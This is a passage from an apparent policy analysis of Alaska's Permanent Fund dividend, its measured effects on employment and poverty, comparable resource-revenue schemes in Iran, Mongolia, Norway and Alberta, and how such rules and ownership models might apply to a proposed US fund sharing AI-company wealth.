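The fund itself has done well. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts its value at $91.9 billion and reports that it supplied about two thirds of the revenue the state could spend freely. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that the state took $4.0 billion from the fund for fiscal 2027. The $1,000 dividend used about 15% of that, while the formula would have used more than half.

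The constitution stops the legislature from spending the principal, but not from letting inflation reduce its value. In the past the legislature often moved some earnings into the principal to make up for inflation. In fiscal 2026 the fund earned $8.2 billion, but the legislature made no such transfer for the second year running, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). If prices rise by 3% a year, the existing principal loses about 6% of its purchasing power over two years without a transfer. The earnings that weren't transferred are still in the fund, in an account that the legislature can spend by an ordinary vote.

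### Effects on work

Because almost everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, researchers cannot compare recipients with other Alaskans. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) instead compares Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to match Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education between 1977 and 1981. For employment, these states included Utah, Wyoming and Washington. If the dividend had made people stop working, employment in the real Alaska should have fallen below employment in the synthetic Alaska after 1982.

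The dividend had no clear effect on employment. Between 1982 and 2014, the share of people with jobs was on average 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in a combination of other states used to estimate employment without the dividend. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times for other states and years in which no dividend had started, to see how often such a gap appears by chance. About 94% of those comparisons produced a larger gap.

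Part-time work increased by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. The increase was largest among married women, at 3.5 points. Some people may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, while others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

Earlier research on lottery winners suggests that extra income of this size should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that recipients' spending created jobs and offset much of this fall. They estimate from other studies that the spending would add about 1.0 point, which leaves an expected fall of 0.7 points. Their confidence interval is too wide to rule out a fall of that size. In a 2018 study, Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskan families of different sizes, which receive different total amounts, and found that people worked fewer hours when their families received more. That method misses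 any jobs that the spending creates across the state, so the two findings are compatible.

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, just before the dividend began, which complicates the comparison. Higher take-home pay may have drawn more people into work and hidden a small negative effect of the dividend. The results are good evidence that a payment of one or two thousand dollars doesn't cause people to leave work in large numbers, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a dividend large enough to live on.

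### Effects on poverty

The effect on poverty is clearer. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) used census records from 1990 onwards to calculate how many Alaskans would have been poor without the dividend, adding back the dividends paid to children, which official statistics often miss. Berman found that the dividend had reduced the number of people below the federal poverty line by 20% to 40%. Without it, up to 15% of children would have lived in poor families instead of 10%. Among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, it lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. The dividend had little effect on overall inequality, lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.02.

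Berman subtracts the dividend and assumes that everything else stays the same. People might have worked more without it, or the state might have spent the money on other help for the poor. The estimates therefore probably slightly overstate the effect of ending the dividend.

The dividend's effect on poverty has also weakened. In an earlier study, *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples* (2018), Berman found that the dividend cut the number of poor Indigenous people in rural areas by 46% in 2000 but by only 22% in 2011–2015. Over the same period, the average dividend fell from $1,964 to $1,382, before adjusting for inflation. According to a summary of the study by Alaska Common Ground, a civic group, poor Alaskans' incomes had also fallen further below the poverty line, so it took more money to lift them over it. The decline began before the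 cuts, while the legislature was still following the formula.

The cuts since then have been much larger. The formula would have given a family of four $15,200 in 2025, nearly half the federal poverty line for a family that size, but the state paid $4,000.

### Whether recipients guarded the fund

For more than thirty years, events mostly proved Hammond right. His successor, Bill Sheffield, came within one vote of abolishing the dividend before deciding that doing so would destroy his political career. In 1999 the legislature asked voters to approve a budget plan that used some of the fund's earnings for government, and 83% voted against it. For years most legislators did not dare to spend those earnings, although they could have done so without asking voters because the constitution protects only the principal.

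Legislators also saved far more than the law required. *Permanent Fund "What If" Scenarios* (2021), by the legislature's budget analysts in the Legislative Finance Division, estimates that the fund would have held about $59 billion, instead of its actual $82 billion, if the state had made only the required deposits and had always paid the formula dividend. If the state had also spent the other half of the distributable income on services every year, the fund would have held only about $29 billion. The dividend cuts after 2016 explain some of the gap between $82 billion and $59 billion, but legislators were free to spend the further $30 billion and chose to save it.

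This doesn't prove that fear of dividend recipients held them back, because high oil prices often meant that they did not need the money. Hammond compares the Permanent Fund with the Constitutional Budget Reserve, a second savings account that pays no dividend. The legislature had to repay anything it borrowed from the reserve, but he complains that it had drawn the balance down from several billion dollars to about $2 billion and repaid nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reserve existed to cover deficits. Still, voters showed no comparable anger when it shrank.

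The recipients were much less successful at guarding the dividend itself. Once oil revenue fell, the state had to cut services, bring back an income tax or reduce the dividend, and most Alaskans disliked all three. Recipients would have united against a theft, but they disagreed about how to balance the budget. Hammond had foreseen this. He wrote that voters had tied legislators to a rack, with one group refusing any use of the fund's earnings and another refusing any tax, and he thought the people who refused both were the worst problem.

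Alaskans still have some influence over the dividend. No governor or legislature has skipped a payment, which fits the expectation that politicians are more likely to trim a dividend than abolish it. The two consecutive payments of $1,000 suggest that legislators may regard that amount as a minimum.

Recipients can also endanger the fund. In 2021 Dunleavy and some Republican legislators wanted to withdraw more than the legal limit to pay an extra dividend. If the state had paid the full dividend under the formula in 2026 and kept its other spending from the fund unchanged, it would have withdrawn about $5.7 billion, or 6.2% of the fund's value. With returns of 8% and inflation of 3%, the fund can pay out only about 5% a year without shrinking in real terms. Alaska's lawyers described a similar danger in *Zobel*, that people who share equally will want as much as possible now.

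### Who paid for the cuts

Legislators have a serious argument that smaller dividends protected schools and other services. Paying the full formula in 2025 would have cost an extra $1.7 billion, more than the roughly $1.3 billion the state spends on schools in a year. A family of four would have gained $11,200. But if the legislature had ended school funding to help pay for the larger dividend, a family with two children at school would have lost about $20,000 in state support. Dunleavy's experience in 2019 suggests that many voters preferred their services to a larger cheque.

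Extra revenue does not automatically restore the dividend either. War raised oil prices again in 2026 and brought the state nearly $600 million in extra revenue, of which schools were to get $115 million (Smith 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*). The full $600 million would have paid each dividend recipient another $1,000.

The argument about services leaves out the third option, a tax. Hammond called a dividend cut a "head tax" because it takes the same amount from everyone who lives in Alaska and nothing from anyone else, such as an oil worker who flies in from Texas. In 2025 the cut of $2,800 was 7% of the income of a translator earning $40,000 and 0.7% of the income of a surgeon earning $400,000. Because the federal government taxes the dividend, the surgeon also lost fewer dollars than the translator after tax.

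Alaskans' total income is about $55 billion a year, so a flat income tax of about 3% could have raised the same $1.7 billion. The translator would have paid $1,200 and kept her $2,800, while the surgeon would have paid $12,000. Hammond estimated that nonresidents would pay about 20% of the tax. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for a larger dividend, also argues in *The Friday column* that the cuts fall hardest on middle- and lower-income families, and the arithmetic supports him on this point.

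Hammond once asked a Rotary Club audience whether they would rather lose their dividends or pay an income tax. One member said he did not mind losing his dividend but refused to pay tax on his earnings to fund other people's, and almost everyone agreed. Hammond then suggested an income tax that could never exceed a person's dividend, so that nobody would be worse off than under a cut and poorer people would keep most of their money. Almost everyone accepted that too, but the legislature never passed it. Politicians who supported an income tax had lost their seats, and legislators could cut the dividend without voting for a tax.

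## What other resource-rich states did with the money

No other state has copied Alaska's dividend for long. Iran sent everyone a monthly payment but let inflation destroy its value. Mongolia borrowed to make payments promised in an election, and the Canadian province of Alberta paid its residents once. Norway built a far larger fund than any of them but pays no dividend.

### Iran

Before December 2010, petrol in Iran cost about 10 US cents a litre and diesel less than 2 cents. Karshenas and Tabatabai (2019), in *Universal Basic Income by Default*, report official estimates that cheap energy and food cost the state more than $100 billion a year. About 70% of the benefit went to 30% of the population, because better-off people consumed more. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government raised prices steeply and paid people cash to compensate. The money came from Iranians' higher bills rather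 than from oil exports, so the payment was closer to a carbon-tax rebate than to a dividend from a fund.

The government first meant to pay only poorer households. It asked families to declare their incomes and sorted them into three groups, but so many people objected to their classification that it dropped the plan and paid everyone the same amount.

The law gave households at most half of the extra revenue and reserved the rest for industry, public transport and the government. It also capped the first year's revenue at $20 billion, half of what the government wanted. The government got around the cap by waiting until the last quarter of the fiscal year, then raising prices enough to collect much of a year's revenue in three months. This let it start monthly payments at 455,000 rials ($45) per person, when the law implied about $17.

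For an average household, the payments came to two thirds of the minimum wage. They equalled 28% of median spending per person, according to *From energy subsidies to universal basic income* (2017), an Economic Research Forum column by the economist Djavad Salehi-Isfahani. He and a colleague found no overall reduction in work among recipients. Self-employed people worked more, perhaps because a steady income made it easier to borrow for their businesses.

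Poverty fell quickly, though estimates of how much differ. Enami and Lustig (2018), in *The Wrecking Force of Inflation*, estimate that the direct effect was to cut poverty from 22.5% of the population to 10.6%. A simulation cited by Karshenas and Tabatabai, which compares the third month of the reform with the same period a year earlier, shows a fall of only 4.7 percentage points. *Cash instead of subsidy* finds that the reform reduced households' real consumption by 7–9%, even though it eased poverty for two years. The average household therefore probably lost more from higher prices than it gained in cash, while many of the poorest gained more than they lost.

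The payments also cost more than the government had raised for them. In the first year the agency in charge ran a deficit of about 25%, which the central bank covered by creating money. Inflation passed 40% in 2012–13. Salehi-Isfahani blames the deficit for part of this. Karshenas and Tabatabai point out that inflation fell back during the first year and rose sharply again only after international sanctions had tightened and the currency had collapsed.

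The government kept the monthly payment at 455,000 rials. By 2017 it bought 30% of what it had bought at the start. By 2021 it was worth about $1.50 at the market exchange rate, according to *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022). Enami and Lustig estimate that the payment lost about 40% of its effect on poverty within five years.

Formally removing people from the scheme was much harder. In 2016 parliament passed a law that would have removed about 24 million people. The government dropped about 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints. In 2018, after unrest in about a hundred cities, it quietly abandoned another plan to remove millions of people. Politicians were unable to take the payment away from the rich, but they let it lose its value for everyone, including people who depended on it for food.

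Iran has since replaced more subsidies with cash. In May 2022 the government ended some food subsidies and raised the monthly payment to between 3 and 4 million rials for all but the richest tenth. The World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2024) reports that increases of this kind helped reduce poverty. Reuters' *Iran warns suppliers against overpricing or hoarding goods* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government stopped selling importers cheap foreign currency and promised people about $7 a month for groceries. NIAC's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates Amid Inflation, Protests* gives the amount as 10 million rials, on top of the existing cash. The new payment is 22 times the 2010 payment in rials but less than a sixth of it in dollars.

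A Tehran resident told Ameri (2026), in *Iranians struggle to buy food as war drives up prices*, that by June chicken cost more than twice as much as when the voucher began, but the voucher had not changed. An economist estimated that the minimum calories for one person cost seven times the voucher's value. The government was preparing a larger voucher in October, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

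### Mongolia

Mongolia may be the only developing country that has explicitly tied cash payments to its mining revenue, but *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) describes how politicians chose the amounts during election campaigns. In 2004 the Democratic Party promised about $8 a month for every child and came a close second. The coalition that followed began with a much smaller payment for poor families and extended it to all children in 2006, when copper prices were high.

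In 2008 Mongolia's Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks. The Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party objected that the country couldn't afford it, then promised 1.5 million. Neither party explained where the money would come from. Paying everyone 1.5 million tugriks would have cost about 65% of that year's GDP.

The two parties formed another coalition and in 2009 created the Human Development Fund to collect mining revenue. The law allowed the fund to both save and pay out money but set no limit on either. The fund paid each citizen 120,000 tugriks ($89) in 2010, then 21,000 tugriks ($17) a month from January 2011 to June 2012.

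In 2011 the fund spent almost 800 billion tugriks and received about 300 billion from mining taxes and dividends. Loans and advance payments from mining companies filled the gap. In 2012 the state coal company, Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, handed over $310 million, which left it technically insolvent. It then had to borrow and to sell coal in advance to a Chinese buyer at a heavy discount, so citizens were in effect receiving money from coal that had not yet been mined.

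The payments did help poor people while they lasted. Assuming that people spent all the money and worked as much as before, Yeung and Howes estimate that 33.7% of Mongolians were poor in 2011 and that 47.1% would have been without the payments. But public external debt rose from 31% of GDP in 2010 to 48% in 2012. The fund still owed 1.07 trillion tugriks when the government closed it, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. That is about what the 18 monthly payments of 21,000 tugriks had cost. A new savings fund inherited the debt and could not start saving until 2019.

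Mongolians had protested whenever a payment was late, but did not defend the scheme once its cost became clear. Between 2008 and 2014, the share who wanted the state to pay out mining wealth directly fell from a peak of about 20% to about 10%. About four times as many preferred state investment or spending on health and education. In December 2011, parliament banned parties from promising such payments, and the universal payments ended after the June 2012 election. Payments for children returned that October.

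The ban did not rule out other ways to send people money before elections. In 2011 the government gave each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a form of universal basic capital. Citizens could sell them only to the state, and about a third of the population kept all of theirs. Shortly before the June 2020 election the company, by then profitable, promised each of these people a dividend of 96,480 tugriks ($34). The government also raised the monthly payment for each child from 20,000 to 100,000 tugriks. The 2019 election law forbids campaign promises of "gifts, shares, or their equivalents" from mineral revenue but doesn't mention dividends.

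Owning shares did make some citizens more watchful. A movement named after the 1,072 shares demanded open shareholder meetings and better information about the company, though the state kept almost 85% of the shares and still set the dividend. Mongolia has since tied its saving to money the state has already received. Under a newer law described by the Open Society Forum, one fund receives 34% of the dividends from state-owned mining companies, and another receives half of the extra revenue when mineral prices exceed the level assumed in the budget.

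### Norway

Norway puts all of the state's net cash flow from oil and gas into one fund, and only Parliament can take money out. Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* sets out the guideline that governments have followed since 2001:

yearly withdrawal, over time = expected return after inflation × value of the fund

Norway's government put the expected return on its oil fund at 4% until 2017 and has used 3% since then. Withdrawing money at that rate should preserve the fund's purchasing power. The government's guideline allows larger withdrawals in a recession and smaller ones in a boom.

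The fund is now worth almost 23 trillion kroner, or about 4 million for each inhabitant, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*. That is roughly $400,000 a person, about twenty times what the Sanders fund would hold for each American. For 2027 the government proposed using 608.4 billion kroner of oil money (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026)), and a budget deal in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026)), bringing the total to about 2.7% of the fund.

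The Norwegian government says withdrawals should be well below 3% in most years. This caution makes sense because the fund has become so large relative to the economy. The IMF put its 2024 value at about 490% of mainland GDP, which excludes oil and gas, so a 20% fall would cost Norway almost as much as its mainland economy produces in a year.

If Norway paid out the 2027 withdrawal in cash, every inhabitant would get about 110,000 kroner, or more than $11,000. Instead, the state uses the money to cover the gap between its spending and its non-oil revenue. Arbeiderpartiet's *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens forslag til statsbudsjett* (2026), the governing Labour Party's summary of its budget, lists more money for defence, hospitals, local councils and small-group teaching in schools, along with lower income tax.

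The reasons voters accept this are partly guesswork. Most of them use the hospitals and schools, and a government that gave away 616 billion kroner would have to raise other taxes or cut services by the same amount. Norwegians have also never received a dividend, so no politician has had to take one away. Some voters do object, and the right-wing Progress Party won votes for years by arguing that the state should spend more of its oil money at home.

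Norway does give households one benefit they can see on a bill, a fixed electricity price. In 2027 it will be 45 øre per kilowatt-hour before tax, about 5 US cents. When the market price is higher, the state pays the difference, so the biggest users gain most, as they did from Iran's cheap fuel.

The guideline is not legally binding, so a majority in Parliament could withdraw 6% next year. The guideline has lasted because the main parties have kept to it.

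### Alberta

Alberta created its Heritage Fund in 1976, the same year Alaskans voted for theirs, but used an ordinary law instead of a constitutional amendment. The province at first deposited 30% of its revenue from oil, gas and other resources. It halved that share in the 1980s, when prices fell, and stopped making deposits in 1987. No government made another substantial deposit for almost twenty years.

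In 2005 high energy prices left Alberta with more money than it had planned to spend. Premier Ralph Klein announced a tax-free payment of C$400 to each resident (Government of Alberta's *$400 rebate cheques will arrive in the new year* (2005)). The cheques began to arrive in January 2006 and cost C$1.4 billion, about a sixth of a surplus that peaked at C$8.7 billion. Klein told Petroleum News that the payment depended on windfalls and that people shouldn't expect another, and the province has never repeated it.

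The province also put C$1 billion into the Heritage Fund, which had been worth C$13.6 billion, according to the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Fund receives billion-dollar injection from 2005-06 surplus* (2006). The province added C$382 million to protect the fund against inflation. The Government of Alberta's *A History of the Heritage Fund* gives the fund's value in September 2007 as C$16.1 billion, or about C$4,600 for each Albertan. By then the fund had earned about C$30 billion over 31 years, and the province had spent most of those earnings. After 2008, the province did not make another substantial deposit for more than a decade.

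A political scientist quoted in CTV News' *'Ralph Bucks' 14 years later* called Klein's payment a "typical populist approach". But at a 5% payout, leaving each person's C$400 in the fund would have given them only C$20 a year, and few voters would have given a premier credit for that.

Alberta's larger mistake was to save only what was left over. The province has no sales tax and relied on resource revenue to pay for services, so it had a surplus to deposit only in very good years. Norway deposits all of its oil revenue first, and Parliament then has to vote to take money out.

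### Why the outcomes differed

| | Iran | Mongolia | Norway | Alberta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Higher domestic fuel prices | Mining revenue, advances and loans | Oil and gas revenue | Budget surplus from oil and gas |
| Rule | Fixed monthly sum | Sum based on election promises | About 3% of the fund each year | One-off decision |
| Amount per person | $45 a month in 2010 | $17 a month in 2011–12 | No cash, but over $11,000 a year of public spending | C$400 once |
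| Visibility | Monthly deposit | Monthly deposit | Low | One cheque |
| Protection against inflation | None | None | State spends only the return above inflation | Occasional deposits |
| Debt beforehand | Little foreign debt | External public debt of 31% of GDP | Far more assets than debts | Province had cleared its debt |
| Institutions | Authoritarian state | Young democracy with weak controls | Long-established democracy | Long-established democracy |

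People in Iran and Mongolia defended only the part of the payments they could see. Iranians resisted losing their deposits and Mongolians protested when theirs came late, but neither group could preserve the money's value or stop the borrowing. Hammond's idea that recipients guard a fund also requires a fund to exist. Iran had no principal to guard, and most Mongolians learned what their payments had cost only after the state had spent the money.

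Even at 3% a year, far below Iran's rate, inflation would cut the purchasing power of a dividend fixed at $1,023 by 45% in twenty years, without any politician voting to reduce it. A payout set as a share of the fund avoids this only if the fund keeps up with prices.

Debt was the main limit on Mongolia's choices. During the 2008–09 financial crisis it had to accept an IMF loan that required it to end universal payments, but the government restarted them within about a year of the loan. Norway and Alberta could save because they had few creditors to pay. The United States has much stronger institutions than Mongolia had and can borrow in its own currency, but it too would be paying a dividend while running a large deficit.

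Alberta was as democratic as Norway and started its fund earlier, yet it saved far less per person, so good institutions were not enough. Norway's larger oil and gas reserves per person explain part of the difference, and the order in which each government saved and spent explains another part. Four cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly, and the sanctions on Iran and the swings in copper prices in Mongolia would have strained any scheme.

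### How far AI wealth resembles oil

Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78% because a company can't move an oilfield to avoid the tax. An AI company can move its software, patents and next training run abroad. Data centres are the closest equivalent to an oilfield, since the building and its power supply are hard to move. But the chips inside become outdated within a few years, and the owner can install their replacements in another country. A state therefore has more bargaining power over an existing data centre than over the next one.

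Oil is easy to measure. Inspectors can meter the barrels that leave a field and value them at a world price. A state can meter the electricity that enters a data centre just as easily, but a megawatt-hour might serve thousands of paying customers or train a model that never earns anything. Token counts track sales more closely but are hard to verify.

Future profits are uncertain in both industries, as Alaska found in 2014 and Mongolia in 2008. But an oil state at least knows roughly how much oil it has, and it gets paid as long as the world needs that oil. An owner of AI shares has no such assurance, because competition could shrink developers' profits even as AI became more useful. A government that borrowed against its AI shares to start paying citizens early would repeat Mongolia's mistake with coal.

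Unlike oil, AI doesn't run out. Norway has to save because every barrel it sells leaves less in the ground. A state that taxed AI profits could reasonably spend more of the money straight away, as long as the profits continued.

A state that owned AI shares would have more reason to follow Norway, which invests its oil revenue in shares and bonds from thousands of companies abroad, so it would still have the fund if oil became worthless. The Sanders fund would keep its money in AI. To spread its risk as Norway does, it would have to sell most of its AI shares and give up the votes that Sanders wants the public to have. Under Norway's 3% spending guideline, it would pay each American about $614 a year instead of $1,023.

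## Rules that could bind later governments to pay

For 25 years, Norwegian governments have followed a spending rule that has no legal force, while Alaska's legislators ignore a dividend formula that is still law. Passing a law is therefore not enough to bind later governments. A rule binds them best when many people would have to agree to break it, or when the money is paid out unless somebody acts to stop it.

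### Constitutional protection

A constitutional clause can stop a legislature from spending a fund's principal. In the United States, adding or removing one would normally require the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so thirteen states could block either. The most recent amendment, which James Madison proposed in 1789, took effect in 1992.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. To protect a payment as well, a constitution has to specify a number, which may be wrong a decade later. New Mexico's constitution used to set the yearly payout from its largest permanent fund, which mainly supports schools, at 5% of the fund's average value over five years. When oil money swelled the fund, supporters of early childhood education had to campaign for about ten years before voters approved raising the payout to 6.25% in 2022.

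Guaranteeing a fixed dollar amount would be riskier than guaranteeing a percentage, because after a crash the state might be able to pay it only by spending the principal that the constitution also protects. Under either guarantee, Congress could still tax the dividend or cut other benefits by the same amount without amending the constitution.

### A payout that needs no vote

Under an automatic payout rule, the dividend is paid each year without a new budget vote. A later legislature can repeal the rule by ordinary law, but it needs a majority to do so. Social Security pensions continue unless Congress passes a law to stop them, whereas the national parks need a new funding law every year to stay open. Alaska's constitution forbids such a rule for the state's dividend, but the US Constitution does not prohibit one.

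A rule that binds later governments to pay the dividend keeps money going out even when the country needs it for something else. This drawback seems modest, since a legislature that broadly agrees there is an emergency can suspend the payment within days.

Social Security also shows that an automatic rule can leave the reserve behind it unprotected. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, the 1935 law was meant to build a large reserve from payroll taxes. Business groups and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg feared that the government would use it to buy up private companies. Congress allowed the reserve to hold only Treasury securities, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan for a large reserve.

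Congress used much of the money for the programme's own beneficiaries, though the essay treats the episode as a warning that governments redirect savings. In 1939 it brought the first monthly pensions forward from 1942 to 1940 and added benefits for wives, widows and children. The pensions have continued ever since. Alaska protected its savings rather than the payment, which shrank.

### Independent boards

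An independent board stops politicians from choosing the investments, so a minister could not make the fund overpay for a friend's company. The Hoover Institution considers Canada's public pension fund the clearest example. The fund manages more than C$700 billion, which the law keeps separate from the government's own money. Its board, rather than elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy.

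The federal government cannot change these rules without the consent of two thirds of the provinces, containing two thirds of their combined population. The United States could easily copy the board but not the provinces' veto, because Congress can change a federal fund without asking the states.

If an independent board runs the fund, an elected government cannot use the fund to pursue its policies, even popular ones. In Norway, Parliament still argues about which companies the fund should refuse to own. Such a board also has no power over money once it has left the fund. Alaska's dividend shrank while professional managers were earning good returns, because legislators decided how to use those returns.

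### A separate trust

In a legal trust, trustees hold assets for beneficiaries, who can sue if anybody misuses them. In 1956 Congress gave Alaska the right to a million acres to hold in trust for mental health services, and in 1978 the legislature turned the land into ordinary state property. Vern Weiss, whose son needed treatment, sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ordered the state to restore the trust in 1985, and a 1994 settlement gave the trust $200 million and nearly a million acres.

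The same court ruled against the dividend's defenders in 2017. The patients had a stronger claim because their trust's terms came from federal law, which Alaska's legislature could not change. A national AI trust would lack that protection, since Congress could change the terms it had written.

A government account can be called a trust fund without legally being a trust. The Social Security trust funds are accounts at the Treasury, and the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no accrued property right to their benefits. Ephram Nestor had paid in for 19 years, but the government stopped his pension after deporting him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. The Sanders fund would also be a Treasury trust fund.

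A true trust could give citizens enforceable rights, but it would be hard to adapt. If its terms promised everyone an equal share, the trustees could not pay more to a translator who had lost her job, and any beneficiary could sue them if they tried.

### What the Sanders bill guarantees

The Sanders bill creates an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, whose seven members are appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The President must choose them from seven lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party, but the leaders could list sympathetic independents for the other three seats.

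The US Senate text doesn't set the number of names a list must contain. A list with one name would leave the President no choice, and a court might object because the Constitution gives the President the power to nominate. The bill gives all commissioners five-year terms and doesn't stagger those terms, so most of the first group would leave at about the same time.

The rules against private conflicts of interest are stricter. Commissioners may not own shares in the AI companies they oversee or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they may not join one for five years afterwards. At least once a quarter, they must publish how they vote the fund's shares.

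Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to the US Senate record. It lets the President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days later, the Supreme Court put that protection in doubt by striking down a similar one for members of the Federal Trade Commission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

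*The End of the Independent Agency*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, reports that the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The protection for Sanders's commissioners would probably fail, because they would sit inside the Treasury and use government shares to promote public safety and workers' welfare. Sanders could still argue that they are only investors.

The central bank may be different. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a second ruling that day, which held that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before firing her. That ruling was narrow and offers little help to a new commission. The lists may now be a better safeguard than the limits on removal, because a president who fired a commissioner would still have to choose a replacement from a list and win the Senate's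 approval.

None of this protects the dividend, because the commission doesn't decide what citizens receive. The US Senate summary says the fund "would pay out an annual dividend of 5% of its value" for "direct payments" and "other measures". But the bill says only that 5%, less running costs, is "authorized to be appropriated", which means Congress must still pass an appropriation before any money can be spent. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised. It could legally appropriate nothing, and citizens would then receive no dividend.

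Congress could also spend the full amount without paying much cash. The bill allows spending on direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide". If Congress took the full $350 billion, gave $340 billion to Medicare and paid out the rest, each American would receive $29. If it then cut Medicare's ordinary funding by the same amount, patients would get no extra care, and most of the dividend would have gone towards reducing the deficit. The payments also need not be equal or go to everyone.

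Congress would also have a ready excuse for paying less, because AI companies pay few dividends and the bill does not require the fund to sell shares.

The bill's loose wording commits the government to collecting shares but leaves the payment to later politicians. That would let Congress send more to people who had lost their work, and it fits Sanders's wish for the fund to pay for services as it grows. A stronger clause would order the Treasury to pay half of the yearly amount in equal cash sums, with no further vote. Each sum would be about $510 at the start, and Congress would have to repeal the clause openly to stop the payments.

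### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control citizens have over the capital that produces it. Philanthropy gives citizens no control. Robot owners might make a yearly transfer because each valued the others' cooperation and all of them expected the transfer, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

A basic income gives citizens a little control, because they elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens hold the votes and receive the dividends directly, so they don't depend on the state to pass either on.

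Trammell and Ho add an extreme version in which each citizen also has a device that can shut down or destroy some of the equipment. People whose labour was worth little could then switch off a machine, much as workers today can go on strike. Trammell and Ho recognise the immense risks of attaching such a device to critical infrastructure and use the idea mainly to show how far citizens' control over the equipment could go.

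They also accept that control can mean a secure claim to the money or influence over the company. A citizen with one share in 342 million would have a safer claim to the money than she would through a fund. But she could not replace the company's directors, as a fund that owns half of it can, and her shares might carry no votes at all. The Sanders fund puts half of the votes in public hands but gives no citizen a secure claim to the money.

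Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to provide capital rather than pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People may save too little or invest badly, especially if they have always lived on wages. Concentrated ownership may harm everyone, in which case each shareholder protects her neighbours as well as herself. A large fund may also be able to invest in private companies that are closed to small investors.

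The strongest reason seems to be the danger of concentrated ownership. It is sensible for a translator to spend her cash on rent, but if millions of people do the same, a few investors will end up owning the AI companies.

### When citizens own the shares

This happened quickly in Russia. Between 1992 and 1994, the government offered each of its roughly 148 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Citizens could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

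Prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, wiping out most families' savings. Many people sold their vouchers for cash, often for less than $20. At $20 each, all the vouchers were worth about $3 billion, very little for large parts of Russian industry. Others gave their vouchers to investment funds that later collapsed. Factory managers and outside investors bought vouchers and workers' shares in bulk, and within a few years ownership was highly concentrated.

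The vouchers don't explain everything, since some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995. The state pledged its shares in oil and metal companies to banks in return for loans it did not repay, and the lenders or their associates ended up with the companies cheaply. But a family that needed food had good reason to sell a voucher, however much it might be worth later.

The same would apply to people who had lost their wages to AI. If 5% of the remaining owners sold their shares each year, only 36% of the original owners would still hold theirs after twenty years, and those who had sold would probably include most of the people the scheme was meant to help.

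A ban on selling solves this only if it also covers borrowing against the shares. Otherwise a lender could advance the translator $5,000 and take her shares if she failed to repay. Trammell and Ho point out that it is already illegal to borrow against future Social Security payments. But a ban would also stop the translator from selling shares to pay for an operation. A state could permit a few exceptions, but it would then have to decide whose emergency was serious enough.

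Personal ownership makes it harder, though not impossible, for a government to divert the money. From 2010, Hungary's government threatened the future state pensions of about 3 million people unless they moved their private pension savings, held in accounts in their own names, to the state. Almost all of them did, and the government used much of the money for its debts and its budget.

### Trump Accounts

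The United States could provide universal basic capital through Trump Accounts, the retirement accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, according to the IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations* (2025). The Treasury pays $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose family applies.

Until the year the child turns 18, the account's cash can go only into low-fee funds that track an index of mainly American companies, and the child cannot make withdrawals. After that, ordinary retirement-account rules apply. An owner who withdraws money before age 59½ generally pays an extra 10% tax, with exceptions for uses such as university costs and a first home.

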